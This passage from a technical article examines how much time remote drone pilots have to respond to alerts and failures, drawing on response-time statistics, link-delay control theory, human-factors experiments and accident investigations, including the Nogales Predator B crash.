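An aircraft keeps moving while its pilot works out what an alert means. In Rugby in November 2021, a pilot working without an observer looked down to read two messages on the controller of a small DJI Phantom 4 Pro and could not find the aircraft again. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), one message was a warning that the aircraft had lost its heading reference because of magnetic interference, with a prompt to fly manually. Manual flying required sight of the aircraft, which the pilot had lost. The pilot ordered it to return home, but it could not respond without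 a heading reference.

The pilot does not always have to find the cause of an alert before acting. A pilot who orders a quadcopter to hold as soon as an alert appears can work out the cause while it hovers. Holding helps if the danger lies ahead on the route, but not if another aircraft is approaching or a motor is failing.

The aircraft's response time needs a clear end point, which depends on how the time available is measured. If the time available ends at the moment of collision, the response time includes the whole manoeuvre that avoids it. If the designer has already subtracted the manoeuvre from the time available, the response time includes only the delay before the manoeuvre begins.

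The calculation also assumes that the command works. At Goodwood Aerodrome in July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a prototype Alauda Airspeeder and used the "kill switch" meant to end the flight at once. The switch had no effect and the aircraft climbed, according to Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, so a quicker reaction would not have helped.

### Why an average response time misleads

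Response times vary between pilots, and from one alert to the next for the same pilot. Most are close to a typical value, but a few are far longer because the pilot was busy or misread the display. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve, is a convenient way to describe this pattern.

Suppose that the pilot's four parts, from noticing to entering the command, have a median of 10 seconds and a spread parameter of 0.5. These values are only illustrative, and a real assessment should take them from experiments with remote pilots. The share of responses that arrive within t seconds is then

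Φ(ln(t ÷ 10) ÷ 0.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Time for the pilot, t | ln(t ÷ 10) | Divided by 0.5 | Share of responses in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | −0.105 | −0.21 | 42% |
| 20 s | 0.693 | 1.39 | 92% |
| 30 s | 1.099 | 2.20 | 99% |

The average of this distribution is 11.3 seconds, a little above the median because the slow responses raise it. If a pilot has 12 seconds to act, about 36% of responses would come too late, even though the average response time is under 12 seconds.

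The spread of response times matters as much as the median. If the median is still 10 seconds and the pilot has 20 seconds to respond, 99.7% of responses are in time when the spread parameter is 0.25, but only 76% are when it is 1. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a report gives only a typical response time.

The equipment also uses some of the available time. If detection takes 2 seconds, the link 0.5 seconds in each direction and the aircraft 4 seconds to respond, the pilot has only 13 of the 20 seconds available, and the share of responses made in time drops from 92% to 70%. To get back to 92%, the designer could provide 7 more seconds of warning or make the equipment faster. Training the pilot to respond faster would also help, but the median response time would have to fall from 10 seconds to 6.5.

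The designer can convert these times into a distance for an approaching aeroplane. At 100 knots, an aeroplane covers about 169 feet per second. Suppose it is flying towards a hovering delivery drone whose operator wants to keep it 2,000 feet away, the horizontal margin that UPS chose. An alert at about 5,100 feet allows for the equipment's 7 seconds and the average response of 11.3 seconds, but only 60% of responses would preserve the margin. Preserving it in 99% of cases takes 37 seconds in total, so the alert has to come at about 8,250 feet.

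The time available is also uncertain. If it has a median of 20 seconds and the same spread as the pilot's response time, and the two vary independently, the chance of acting in time falls from 92% to 84%, before subtracting any time for the equipment. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a storm that shortens the time available for one aircraft may also threaten several others, which would slow the pilot's response.

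A lognormal curve also assumes that every pilot responds eventually. If pilots miss 5% of alerts altogether, no amount of extra time brings the success rate above 95%. An assessor should ask for the number of missed alerts separately, because an average of the recorded responses leaves them out.

### Nine seconds over West Bridgford

At about 4.23am on 1 June 2026, police in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, were searching for suspects with a DJI Matrice 300, a 7.2 kg quadcopter. UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026), a news account of the AAIB's November findings, reports that about four minutes after take-off, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check that the motor arms were secure. Nine seconds later, more warnings appeared, including one for a propulsion system error. The pilot looked up and saw the aircraft falling. It hit a residential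 street without injuring anyone, but the AAIB thought it would probably have killed a person it struck.

A second article from UKNIP (2026) adds that the pilot had begun to bring the drone back after the first warning, when it was about 380 feet up and 355 metres away. To reach the pilot in nine seconds, it would have had to fly at 39 metres per second, or about 140 km/h, without slowing down to land. To land directly below in the same nine seconds, it would have had to descend at an average of 13 metres per second, starting the moment the warning appeared. At an assumed controlled descent rate of 5 metres per second, landing would have taken 23 seconds.

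Even a pilot who responded instantly could therefore not have landed the drone safely. In the illustrative distribution, 42% of pilots enter a command within nine seconds, but landing would have taken a further 23 seconds. A quick pilot could at most have chosen where the drone fell. A pilot who responded in three seconds could have flown it for six seconds at 10 metres per second, moving it 60 metres. That might have taken it clear of the road, if the pilot knew in the dark what lay in each direction.

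Once the arm had folded, the pilot could not have saved the drone by flying it manually. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022), a report on an earlier crash of the same model, found that an arm folding in flight had made the thrust uneven and caused the loss of control. Another Matrice 300 stopped responding as it returned to its landing site in Gloucestershire in August 2021, and the AAIB (2022) thought that an unlocked arm might explain this. In West Bridgford, flight data showed the drone about 250 feet up and descending at 3,740 feet per minute. At that rate it would hit the ground in about four seconds. Only a parachute might still have helped, and an automatic trigger would have been far more likely than a person to release it in time.

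DJI concluded that the rear right arm was not correctly installed before take-off, so the drone had already flown with the fault for four minutes when the system raised an alert. That left about nine seconds in which anyone could act. The pilot had put the arms in position at the start of his shift, but the checklist didn't require him to check them again before every flight. Checking them by hand before take-off would have found the fault, whereas reacting faster to the alert would have changed very little.

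Some failures give even less warning. Near a sports event in Leeds in March 2019, the pilot of a DJI Matrice 210 was bringing it back because of rain when they saw it "wobble" slightly. According to the AAIB, an electronic speed controller, which regulates a motor, had failed. The drone flipped over near its landing site and fell about 3 metres, which takes roughly 0.8 seconds.

Control can also be lost quickly during the change from hovering to forward flight. At Finmere in August 2025, an ARC Aerosystems test aircraft pitched up, rolled and flew into the ground during this change. Citing the flight logs, the AAIB reports that the control system had sent one motor a command outside its permitted range. The motor powered down, which triggered a similar effect on another motor. At Aberporth in April 2026, a Tekever AR3 stalled and went out of control during the same phase of flight, according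 to a brief entry from the AAIB (2026).

### Failures that leave minutes

A weakening battery usually leaves the pilot far more time, but each intervention has its own deadline. Suppose a drone is 2 km from home with 400 seconds of battery left. Flying back at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds and landing takes 60, so the pilot has 140 seconds to order it home. The pilot has 340 seconds to order a landing nearby instead. But a headwind of 5 metres per second would double the flight home to 400 seconds, leaving no battery for the landing, so it would already be too late to order the drone home. A pilot who watches only the battery percentage may not realise this.

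Police flying another Matrice 210 in Poole, Dorset, had a similar accident in November 2020. According to the *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*, published by the British aviation safety programme CHIRP, one of the drone's two batteries disconnected shortly after take-off, which restricted its maximum speed. The wind at 400 feet was stronger than forecast and faster than the drone could then fly. The drone drifted out of the pilot's sight, and then the link broke. When the battery ran low, the drone began to land automatically and hit the wall of a house.

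At that height, a return command could not have brought the drone home against the wind, however early the pilot gave it. It might have helped to descend, since wind is usually weaker lower down, or to land early at a clear site, but the pilot could do neither once the link was lost. In a failure like this, responding in 30 seconds instead of 10 may make no difference, while misjudging the wind can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

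When an aircraft drifts off its route, the pilot has time to act only if someone or something detects the drift. An aircraft moving sideways at 1 metre per second towards a boundary 100 metres away reaches it in 100 seconds. If the software raises no alert until the aircraft is 60 metres off course, 40 seconds remain. If the position sensor is wrong, the display may show the aircraft on its route, and the software will raise no alert.

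Flight termination also has a deadline. A falling aircraft can travel sideways, so a termination system has to act while the aircraft can still come down inside the sterile area, the zone kept free of people. In March 2025, one of 540 drones flying as a swarm in Durham climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres, where its motors cut automatically. A fall from that height takes more than six seconds, and the AAIB reports that the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the sterile area. Investigators attributed the drone's false estimates of position and altitude to vibration, possibly from a worn motor.

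A pilot with extra time may also be tempted to keep trying. In November 2024, the crew of a French Navy Camcopter S-100, an uncrewed helicopter, saw a high engine temperature while it was hovering near its ship. Aerossurance's *Schiebel Camcopter S-100 Water Impact* (2026) reports that they attempted a circuit to let the engine cool. The aircraft came down in the Gulf of Guinea. During a search near Durham in December 2025, a DJI M30T began to return home because its battery was low, but the AAIB (2026) records that the return was cancelled and the drone collided with something while under manual control. The AAIB did not fully investigate that case and says it cannot guarantee the accuracy of such entries.

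### What delay does to hand flying

A contingency command crosses the link once, and the onboard automation then carries it out without further link delay. If the round trip takes an extra second, the command takes effect a second later. For the illustrative pilot with 20 seconds available, that extra second lowers the share of responses made in time from 92% to 90%.

A pilot flying by hand bases each correction on the result of the last. A pilot who sees the left wing drop moves the stick to the right, but the picture on the screen does not change at first. If the pilot adds more right stick while waiting, the combined input rolls the aircraft past level. The pilot then corrects to the left, again too late, and each swing can be larger than the one before.

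Control theory gives the point at which this happens. The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer helped develop in the 1960s, treats the pilot and aircraft as a single system that, after a delay, corrects an error at a rate proportional to the error's size. The crossover frequency, ω, measures how strongly the pilot corrects errors, and therefore how fast a disturbance the pilot can handle. The total delay, T, includes the delays in the link and displays and the pilot's reaction time.

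Without any delay, the response lags the error by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The delay adds a further lag of ωT. When the total reaches half a cycle, or π radians, each correction arrives in the wrong direction and feeds the error. Control is therefore stable only if

π/2 + ωT < π, which means ω < π/(2T).

The limit falls from 5.2 radians per second with a total delay of 0.3 seconds to 1.2 with a delay of 1.3 seconds. One full swing at the limit lasts four times the delay, so it lengthens from 1.2 seconds to 5.2 seconds. Pilots also need a margin below the limit, because an oscillation at the limit never dies away. A common margin of an eighth of a cycle halves both frequencies.

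The extra second that worsened the contingency command's result by two percentage points therefore makes a pilot flying by hand more than four times slower at correcting disturbances. The formula describes a simple tracking task, and real aircraft add further lags.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports broadly similar results for people driving a mobile robot remotely. Their speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers deliberately slowed down to keep control, but the pilot of a fixed-wing aircraft can slow down only so far, because the wing stalls below a certain speed.

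*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examined steering along a lane using delayed images. The share of completed runs fell from 100% at the baseline to 50% at the second level of delay and 10% at the fifth. The sharp change after the second level suggests a stability limit rather than a gradual decline. According to the paper, unstable runs end early, so averaging errors over completed runs makes control look better than it was. A flight trial that reported landing accuracy only for the aircraft that landed would have the same bias.

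The link's share of the total delay depends on the technology. The following figures are physical minimums or design targets, and a working link may be slower.

| Link | Delay | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 10 km | 0.03 ms one way | Travel time of the signal |
| 4G mobile network | 50 ms | Required limit for the radio part, used in a simulation |
| Mobile network, from 2020 onwards | Under 100 ms | Predicted requirement for remote control, end to end |
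| Satellite in low orbit, 550 km up | 4 ms one way | Shortest travel time up and down |
| Geostationary satellite, 35,786 km up | 240 ms one way | Shortest travel time up and down |

The 50-millisecond limit comes from *Mobile-Network Connected Drones* (2018), which simulated five drones in each cell of a 4G network. The 100-millisecond requirement comes from *A Telecom Perspective on the Internet of Drones*. On a direct radio link, the equipment at either end causes nearly all the delay. Over a geostationary satellite, the pilot waits at least 0.48 seconds to see the effect of a command, even if the equipment adds no delay. That is already longer than the delays at which the robot drivers began to struggle.

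A designer therefore has to measure the total delay from the pilot's input to the picture that shows its effect. *ReDrone5G* (2026), a field trial on public and private 5G networks, measured control and video delay separately. For control, it measured the time from issuing a command at the ground station to receiving an acknowledgement or a changed state. For video, it measured the time a frame took to get from the drone's camera system to the ground station. It also recorded jitter, the variation in delay, which makes hand flying harder because the pilot can't get used to a constant lag. Each of its samples is a window of data rather than a separate flight, so a large sample count does not by itself show that the delay would be similar on another day or route.

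### Failure types by time available

The times below are rough estimates for planning. Height, speed and the surroundings can move a failure from one row's range into another's.

| Failure | Time available | Interventions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Motor, motor arm or speed controller fails on a quadcopter | Under 1 s near the ground; seconds at 400 ft | Termination with a parachute, usually too fast for a pilot |
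| Loss of control between hover and forward flight | Seconds | Hand flying within sight over a quick link, with luck; termination |
| Another aircraft approaches | About 10–60 s, depending on when the system detects it | Contingency command; route change if the station allows it |
| Heading or position reference fails | Seconds to minutes | Hand flying while the pilot can see the aircraft; landing if it does not depend on the lost reference |
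| Aircraft drifts towards a boundary | Tens of seconds to minutes; unknown if the failure is silent | Contingency command; change of mode or route; termination while the aircraft would fall inside a clear area |
| Engine overheats | Often minutes, but the engine may stop sooner | Diversion or landing; change of speed or route |
| Wind exceeds the aircraft's top speed | Minutes, until the link or battery fails | Descent or landing; a return against the wind will not work |
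| Battery weakens | Minutes, with an earlier deadline for returning than for landing nearby | Return, diversion or landing, as long as each remains within range |
| Control station freezes | Until the current plan leads somewhere unsafe | Commands from a backup station; cutting the link if the lost-link plan is sound |
| Lost-link plan is wrong | Until the link breaks, possibly hours | Rewriting the route |
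| Link breaks | None for the pilot until it returns | None; the aircraft follows its stored plan |

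## Measured response and takeover by remote pilots

Researchers have timed remote pilots mainly when an alert shows another aircraft on a converging path and the pilot has to steer away from it. There is much less evidence about failures on board. *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how control passes between automation and people. The reviewers examined 188 publications in full and included 52. These cover crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control as well as uncrewed aircraft, so only some concern remote pilots, and even those may not have timed a takeover. The reviewers call the literature base small.

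### Four things to measure

Suppose two pilots are each sent an alert that an aeroplane is converging with their drone. One orders a climb after 8 seconds, sees that the drone is climbing too slowly and orders a turn after 20 seconds. The aeroplane passes 1,500 feet away. The other pilot is looking at a camera picture and never sees the alert.

The pilot who acted took 8 seconds to respond and 20 seconds to respond correctly. The 1,500-foot figure measures how well that pilot controlled the aircraft afterwards. The other pilot never noticed the failure, so that case has no response time and should be counted as a missed failure.

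NASA's researchers recorded several of these steps separately. The timeline in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) starts with the alert, followed by the pilot's call to air traffic control, the controller's approval, and the pilot's first and final commands. It ends after the aircraft completes its manoeuvre. The gap between the first and final commands shows whether the pilot changed their mind.

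### Steering away from other aircraft

The pilots in these experiments had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft. The US standard for large uncrewed aircraft sets this boundary at roughly 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, and adjusts it for how quickly the two aircraft are closing. A pilot who loses well clear has breached a safety margin but may still be far from a collision. The equipment gives a caution when there is time to agree on a manoeuvre with the controller first, and a warning when the pilot should manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards.

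Shively and Fern report three simulations with one uncrewed aircraft per pilot. In the first, pilots took 37.9 seconds on average to send their final command. Depending on the display, the average ranged from 32 to 45 seconds, and pilots failed to stay well clear of other aircraft in 28% to 55% of encounters. The briefing reports that pilots were about 14 seconds faster with the more advanced displays, but its averages for the four displays imply a difference of about 8 seconds.

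The average fell to 16.2 seconds in the second simulation. Better displays may explain only part of the improvement, because the researchers had also changed the test procedures and noted problems with training in the first simulation.

The third simulation compared the two levels of alert. Pilots took 24.0 seconds on average after a caution and 14.1 seconds after a warning. Shively and Fern attribute the difference to the conversation with the controller, although pilots may also hurry more after a warning. In a smaller test with ten pilots, which did not record conversations with controllers, the averages were 9.4 and 7.4 seconds. This smaller difference of 2 seconds suggests that the conversation accounts for most of the 10-second difference in the third simulation.

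Shively and Fern turned these results into a time budget. It allows about 10 seconds for the controller, 15 for the pilot and 30 for the aircraft to manoeuvre. All of this has to happen before the aircraft reaches the well-clear boundary, about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The equipment therefore has to detect the other aircraft about 90 seconds before the closest approach, when it is about 8 nautical miles away.

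The 15 seconds allowed for the pilot are close to the average response time to a warning, which leaves little room for slower responses. Shively and Fern don't report the number of pilots or the spread of individual times for the three main simulations, so a designer can't calculate from their figures how often a pilot would take longer than 15 seconds.

*An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a later NASA experiment in more detail. Twelve active-duty pilots, averaging 1,336 hours on uncrewed aircraft, each supervised one simulated RQ-7 Shadow, a military reconnaissance aircraft. Each pilot flew four trials, each with four scripted conflicts that counted towards the main results. The intruders had no transponder and appeared on the display only within 3.5 nautical miles. The researchers compared two smaller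 versions of the well-clear boundary, which gave the pilots different amounts of warning.

On average, the pilots sent their first command 12.6 seconds after a caution with one boundary and 12.3 seconds after a caution with the other. When a warning came without an earlier caution, the average was 8.5 seconds. The standard errors for the two caution figures, 0.72 and 0.75 seconds, measure the uncertainty of the averages, not the spread of response times. With twelve pilots, a standard error of 0.72 seconds implies that the pilots' own averages had a standard deviation of about 2.5 seconds, and individual responses must have varied more than that.

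The pilots stayed well clear in 99% of 184 conflicts. The two failures came from the same pilot, who changed only the aircraft's height. The simulated Shadow climbed or descended at 500 feet per minute, so it needed 54 seconds to get 450 feet above or below an intruder at the same height. The first alert came on average 53 seconds before the well-clear boundary under one definition and 46 seconds under the other. Even an immediate climb or descent would have left little or no margin, whereas the aircraft could turn at 7 degrees per second.

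The success rate also looks different if one counts pilots instead of conflicts, because one pilot in twelve made this mistake twice.

Intruders that closed quickly left the controller little time to respond. When the encounter began with a caution, pilots notified the controller before 93% of manoeuvres under the more generous boundary, but had approval before only 64%. Under the other boundary, the figures were 76% and 51%. Monk and colleagues explain that pilots often manoeuvred before the controller had answered because the caution had become a warning, at which point the procedure required them to manoeuvre.

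In the debriefing, the pilots called their performance "as good as it gets". They expected long shifts, link delay and a busier radio frequency to slow them down in real operations. They had also met far more conflicts than a pilot would expect in normal service. Vincent, Rorie and colleagues (2021) report NASA's subsequent flight test in *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6*. Using real aircraft and a real link removes some of the simulator's simplifications, but organisers have to arrange the conflicts beforehand, so it is hard to surprise the pilot.

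### Alerts that arrive while the pilot is busy

Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, tried to make the conflicts less expected. Thirty-two instrument-rated pilots each supervised one simulated aircraft on a pre-set route for about 45 minutes. Williams told them their main task was to find and photograph burning trees. Five aircraft came close enough to trigger an alert, but only two required a manoeuvre. In an earlier study by Williams and two co-workers, pilots had faced 32 encounters, all requiring a manoeuvre.

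In one of the two encounters that required a manoeuvre, the pilot heard the alert spoken and saw it on the traffic display. In the other, Williams switched off the sound. Half the pilots also had a box in their main field of view that flashed the text of the alert. Independently of that, half had a display that marked headings and heights to avoid, while the rest had one that showed only the traffic.

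Williams measured the time from the caution until the aircraft began to manoeuvre, which usually included a call to the controller. It averaged 21.0 seconds with sound and 39.9 seconds without. In five of the 64 encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. Williams gave each of these a time of 67 seconds, just above the longest real response, which keeps the missed alerts in the average but counts them as slow responses. Without the five misses, the average without sound would be about 35 seconds.

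All five misses occurred in the 16 encounters where the pilot had neither the sound nor the text box, so pilots missed 31% of those alerts. Among the eight pilots who also had the plainer display, four missed the alert and all eight lost well-clear separation.

When alerts included sound, pilots missed none in 32 encounters. That is too few encounters to show that pilots always notice a spoken alert. Even if pilots missed 9% of audible alerts, a run of 32 without a miss would happen about one time in 20.

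Noticing the alert didn't guarantee that pilots stayed well clear. They lost well clear in 28% of encounters with sound, compared with 66% without it. Williams also scored how far each intruder penetrated the well-clear zone, from 0 (stayed outside) to 100 (collision). The average was about 6 with sound and about 43 when the pilot had neither sound nor a text box, so late or missing responses ended much closer to a collision.

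Williams concluded that pilots with the more helpful display do not need earlier alerts than the US standard already requires, but the data support this only loosely. Three of the eight pilots who had that display with both the sound and the text box lost well clear, compared with none of the eight who had the display and the sound but no text box. The text box is unlikely to have done harm, and with groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. But the small groups also make it hard to rule out that the alerts come too late for some pilots.

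The experiments stop the clock at different moments, so their averages are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Pilots | The clock stops when | Average response | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shively and Fern, first simulation | Not given | The pilot sends the final command | 38 s | 28–55%, by display |
| Shively and Fern, second simulation | Not given | The pilot sends the final command | 16 s | No significant difference between displays |
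| Shively and Fern, third simulation | Not given | The pilot sends the final command | 24 s after a caution, 14 s after a warning | 0–9%, by display |
| Shively and Fern, smaller test | 10 | The pilot sends the final command | 9 s after a caution, 7 s after a warning | Not given |
| Monk and colleagues | 12 | The pilot sends the first command | 12–13 s after a caution, 8.5 s after a warning | 1% |
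| Williams, with sound | 32 | The aircraft starts to manoeuvre | 21 s | 28% |
| Williams, without sound | 32 | The aircraft starts to manoeuvre | 40 s, counting each of 5 misses as 67 s | 66% |

The illustrative pilot's median response of 10 seconds is therefore realistic for someone who expects a conflict, receives a warning and does not have to consult a controller. It is probably too optimistic for a pilot absorbed in another task. Pilots in all these experiments entered a new heading or height at a control station and never took over with a stick, so the experiments did not measure how well a pilot flies by hand after a sudden takeover.

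### Acting on a controller's instruction

Remote pilots also have to follow instructions from air traffic controllers. *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, a summary from California State University, Long Beach, describes research into "measured response", the time between a controller's clearance and the pilot's response. In *Measured Response to UAS Pilot Commands*, Ziccardi timed eight pilots of uncrewed aircraft in a simulation, asking them to respond to commands and carry them out as quickly as possible.

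A pilot told to turn to a particular heading has nothing to diagnose and little to decide, so these experiments mainly measure how long it takes to reply and enter a command. Their times can serve as a minimum for those two steps, but that minimum will be lower for pilots who have agreed to hurry than for pilots on an ordinary shift.

### Failures on board

Traffic conflicts are convenient to study because the alert has a clear start and the distance between the aircraft is easy to measure. Responses to a failing engine or a faulty airspeed sensor are harder to test because the researcher has to decide what counts as correct, and the pilot may do something useful before understanding the fault.

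In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one real event in which they had stepped in unprompted and another in which the system had acted or signalled that the crew needed to act.

Four of the nine problems the system signalled were failures of air data sensors, which measure airspeed and height. The others involved an engine, a generator, a battery sensor, an inertial measurement unit and a communications link. Pilots stepped in unprompted three times to avoid bad weather, three times to deal with a failure the system had not yet reported, twice to correct an input error and once to avoid other traffic.

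Pilots can sometimes catch a failure before the alarm. Those interviewed by Grindley and colleagues said they often noticed a change because the aircraft did something unexpected, such as descending when it should have been level. The interviews cannot show how often this works, because the researchers asked for events that had not ended badly and pilots could not describe failures they never noticed. The study also gives no response times.

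The interviews show why response speed may be a poor measure for this type of failure. One pilot said the modes that hold speed or height can do the opposite of what the pilot asked for, and the pilot then feels an urge to take control until it becomes clear what the automation is doing. Another pilot, faced with unreliable sensor data, added airspeed as protection because the automation might act on the bad data. An experiment that recorded only the time of the first command would count both responses as interventions, whether or not they helped.

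Engine trouble may be especially easy to overlook. Grindley and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Tvaryanas, which found that pilots of uncrewed aircraft scanned the engine readings less when they had only visual cues. Several of the interviewed pilots said that hearing the aircraft had helped them find a problem, or that not hearing it had made a problem harder to solve.

Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested how well pilots monitor for system failures while searching for targets. Thirty-six licensed pilots flew simulated missions with one or two aircraft. An automatic sound alert improved their monitoring and their completion of the mission. This is evidence about how well pilots notice failures during other work, but not about whether they could then have saved a real aircraft with the same fault.

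Monk and colleagues also simulated a generator failure and excess pressure in a tank. The pilots followed an electronic checklist for these faults, but the published response times cover only traffic conflicts. Even a time for completing the checklist would be of limited use, because a pilot given a checklist that matches the alert does not have to diagnose the fault.

Newer experiments do not close this gap. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a US Army report, examines how handoffs and the transparency of automation affect workload, situational awareness and trust. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied a person working with a ground vehicle and a drone. They varied the ground vehicle's automation, while the drone supplied information, so their results apply only indirectly to taking over a drone.

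Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators of automated road vehicles. The experiments on traffic avoidance mostly leave out unnecessary interventions, but a pilot can also lose an aircraft by overriding automation that was handling the situation. Response times don't reveal this error, because pilots who react to everything will respond quickly. A trial should therefore include harmless irregularities and count how often the pilot acts on them.

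### Long quiet shifts

The pilots in the traffic experiments were busy. Even in Williams's relatively calm scenario, they received five alerts within 45 minutes and had fires to photograph. A delivery pilot, by contrast, may watch routine flights for hours before having to respond to a single failure.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which operators supervised several vehicles. The system needed the operator's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best, who did only 1% worse, was distracted for almost a third of it and kept switching attention back to the task.

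Distraction therefore doesn't necessarily lead to poor supervision. Checking the screen regularly works well when tasks can wait until the next check. When a motor arm folded on an aircraft above West Bridgford, the pilot had nine seconds after the first warning. A pilot who checked the screen once a minute would probably not have looked at it in that time unless a sound drew their attention.

*Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) describes another simulation of several aircraft, in which 131 participants carried out undemanding surveillance tasks. Their accuracy on the harder task declined within two hours, especially when the automation was less reliable. The participants told signals apart and counted symbols, so the finding applies to watching sensor pictures. Monitoring of aircraft systems may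 also decline, but the experiment did not measure that.

Mica Endsley, a specialist in situational awareness, told a National Academies workshop that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, people become less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over. If she is right, pilots will respond better in a simulator where something goes wrong every few minutes than they will with an aircraft that almost never fails.

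Startle could also slow a pilot's response. Marchbank reports Hobbs's warning that pilots with little to do may be startled when an emergency interrupts the monotony. Williams considered startle difficult to reproduce in a traffic experiment because participants must learn beforehand what the alerts mean and how to respond. Even the less expected conflicts in that study were meant only to distract pilots from their other work, so the measured delays probably do not include the full effect of startle.

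Observations of real operations are rare and have their own limitations. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes pilots on regular test flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York, including flights beyond visual line of sight. The researchers saw few differences in the pilots' performance or situational awareness as autonomy increased. But they observed few highly autonomous flights and a small group of similar pilots, so they could easily have missed a decline.

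They also relied on surveys and observers' ratings to assess the pilots. A pilot who is unaware of a problem can honestly report being fully aware of the situation. Researchers can test awareness better by asking the pilot for a checkable fact, such as an aircraft's height or destination, or by introducing a fault and recording whether the pilot finds it.

### What the driving studies add

Many experiments have timed drivers taking over from an automated car. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) summarises one by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, with nothing urgent happening. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the system prompted them to take over or hand back control. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and were slower when they had been busy with another task.

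The slowest takeover took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, even though every driver received a clear request. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to allow for the whole range of takeover times instead of the average, and this advice also applies to remote pilots. The effect of a second task fits Williams's finding that pilots searching for fires could miss an alert.

Takeover times measured in drivers do not apply directly to remote pilots. A driver sees the road, feels the car move and has the steering wheel within reach. A remote pilot may first have to select the right aircraft and find a command, which then has to travel over the link. However, a remote pilot may need only to press "hold", while a driver has to resume continuous steering.

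Urgency can lengthen or shorten response times. The drivers in this experiment had no reason to hurry, and some studies of critical situations have found responses within about 7 seconds. But the drivers also knew that another request would come within a minute, and they had no fault to diagnose. A remote pilot dealing with an unexpected failure could therefore take longer than 25.7 seconds, the longest time in the experiment.

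### Failures without a usable measurement

A measurement used in a safety calculation has to come from a similar control station and from pilots who do not expect the failure. It also has to include both the spread of response times and the number of missed failures. Experiments with unsuspecting pilots are expensive because they need many trials and each pilot may provide only one or two good ones. After one staged failure, a pilot will be watching for the next. Showing with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than 1% of alerts takes about 300 independent trials without a miss.

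The studies described here provide no usable response times for the following failures.

| Failure | Nearest evidence | What a designer still needs to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Engine loses power | One interview account; eye-tracking of how pilots scan engine readings | Time until the pilot chooses a suitable landing place or other correct response |
| Air data or navigation sensor gives false readings | Interview accounts of air data and inertial sensor failures | Time to recognise the fault; share of wrong diagnoses |
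| Autopilot behaves unexpectedly | Interview accounts of confusing modes | Unnecessary takeovers; quality of hand flying afterwards |
| Any silent failure | Traffic alerts without sound, which were still visible on the screen | Share of failures that pilots notice with no alert at all |
| Control station freezes or shows old data | Interviewed pilots' complaints about stale data | Time to realise that the display has stopped updating and switch to a backup |
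| Sudden failure after hours without incident | Distraction and surveillance accuracy in simulations of two to four hours | Time to a correct response; share of failures missed |

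## Accidents in which the pilot acted, held back or had no chance

Accident investigators reconstruct what a remote pilot saw, which commands the pilot had and what each command did to the aircraft. Their reports can therefore test the assumption that a pilot will rescue the flight, in conditions that experimenters cannot create. The reports are less reliable on what a different action would have achieved, because nobody tried it.

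### A fuel lever at Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, which the US Air Force calls the MQ-9, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot from the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a control station at Sierra Vista, Arizona. *Brief of Accident* (2007), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two nearly identical consoles in the station. The pilot sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

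The aircraft could be flown from either console, and each had a lever. On the console in control, the lever's forward position kept the fuel valve open and its middle position closed the valve, which stopped the engine. On the other console, the lever set the camera's iris and was usually in the middle.

The pilot took over at 3am, and soon afterwards the data on his screen froze. He decided to move control to the second console. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the two consoles' levers before switching. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and neither used the checklist nor matched the levers. As soon as the second console took control, its lever shut off the fuel.

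| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever registers in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a desert hillside |

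The system detected the engine failure within four seconds. The pilot then had two minutes before the data stopped. He only had to move the lever forward, and the engine would normally restart automatically.

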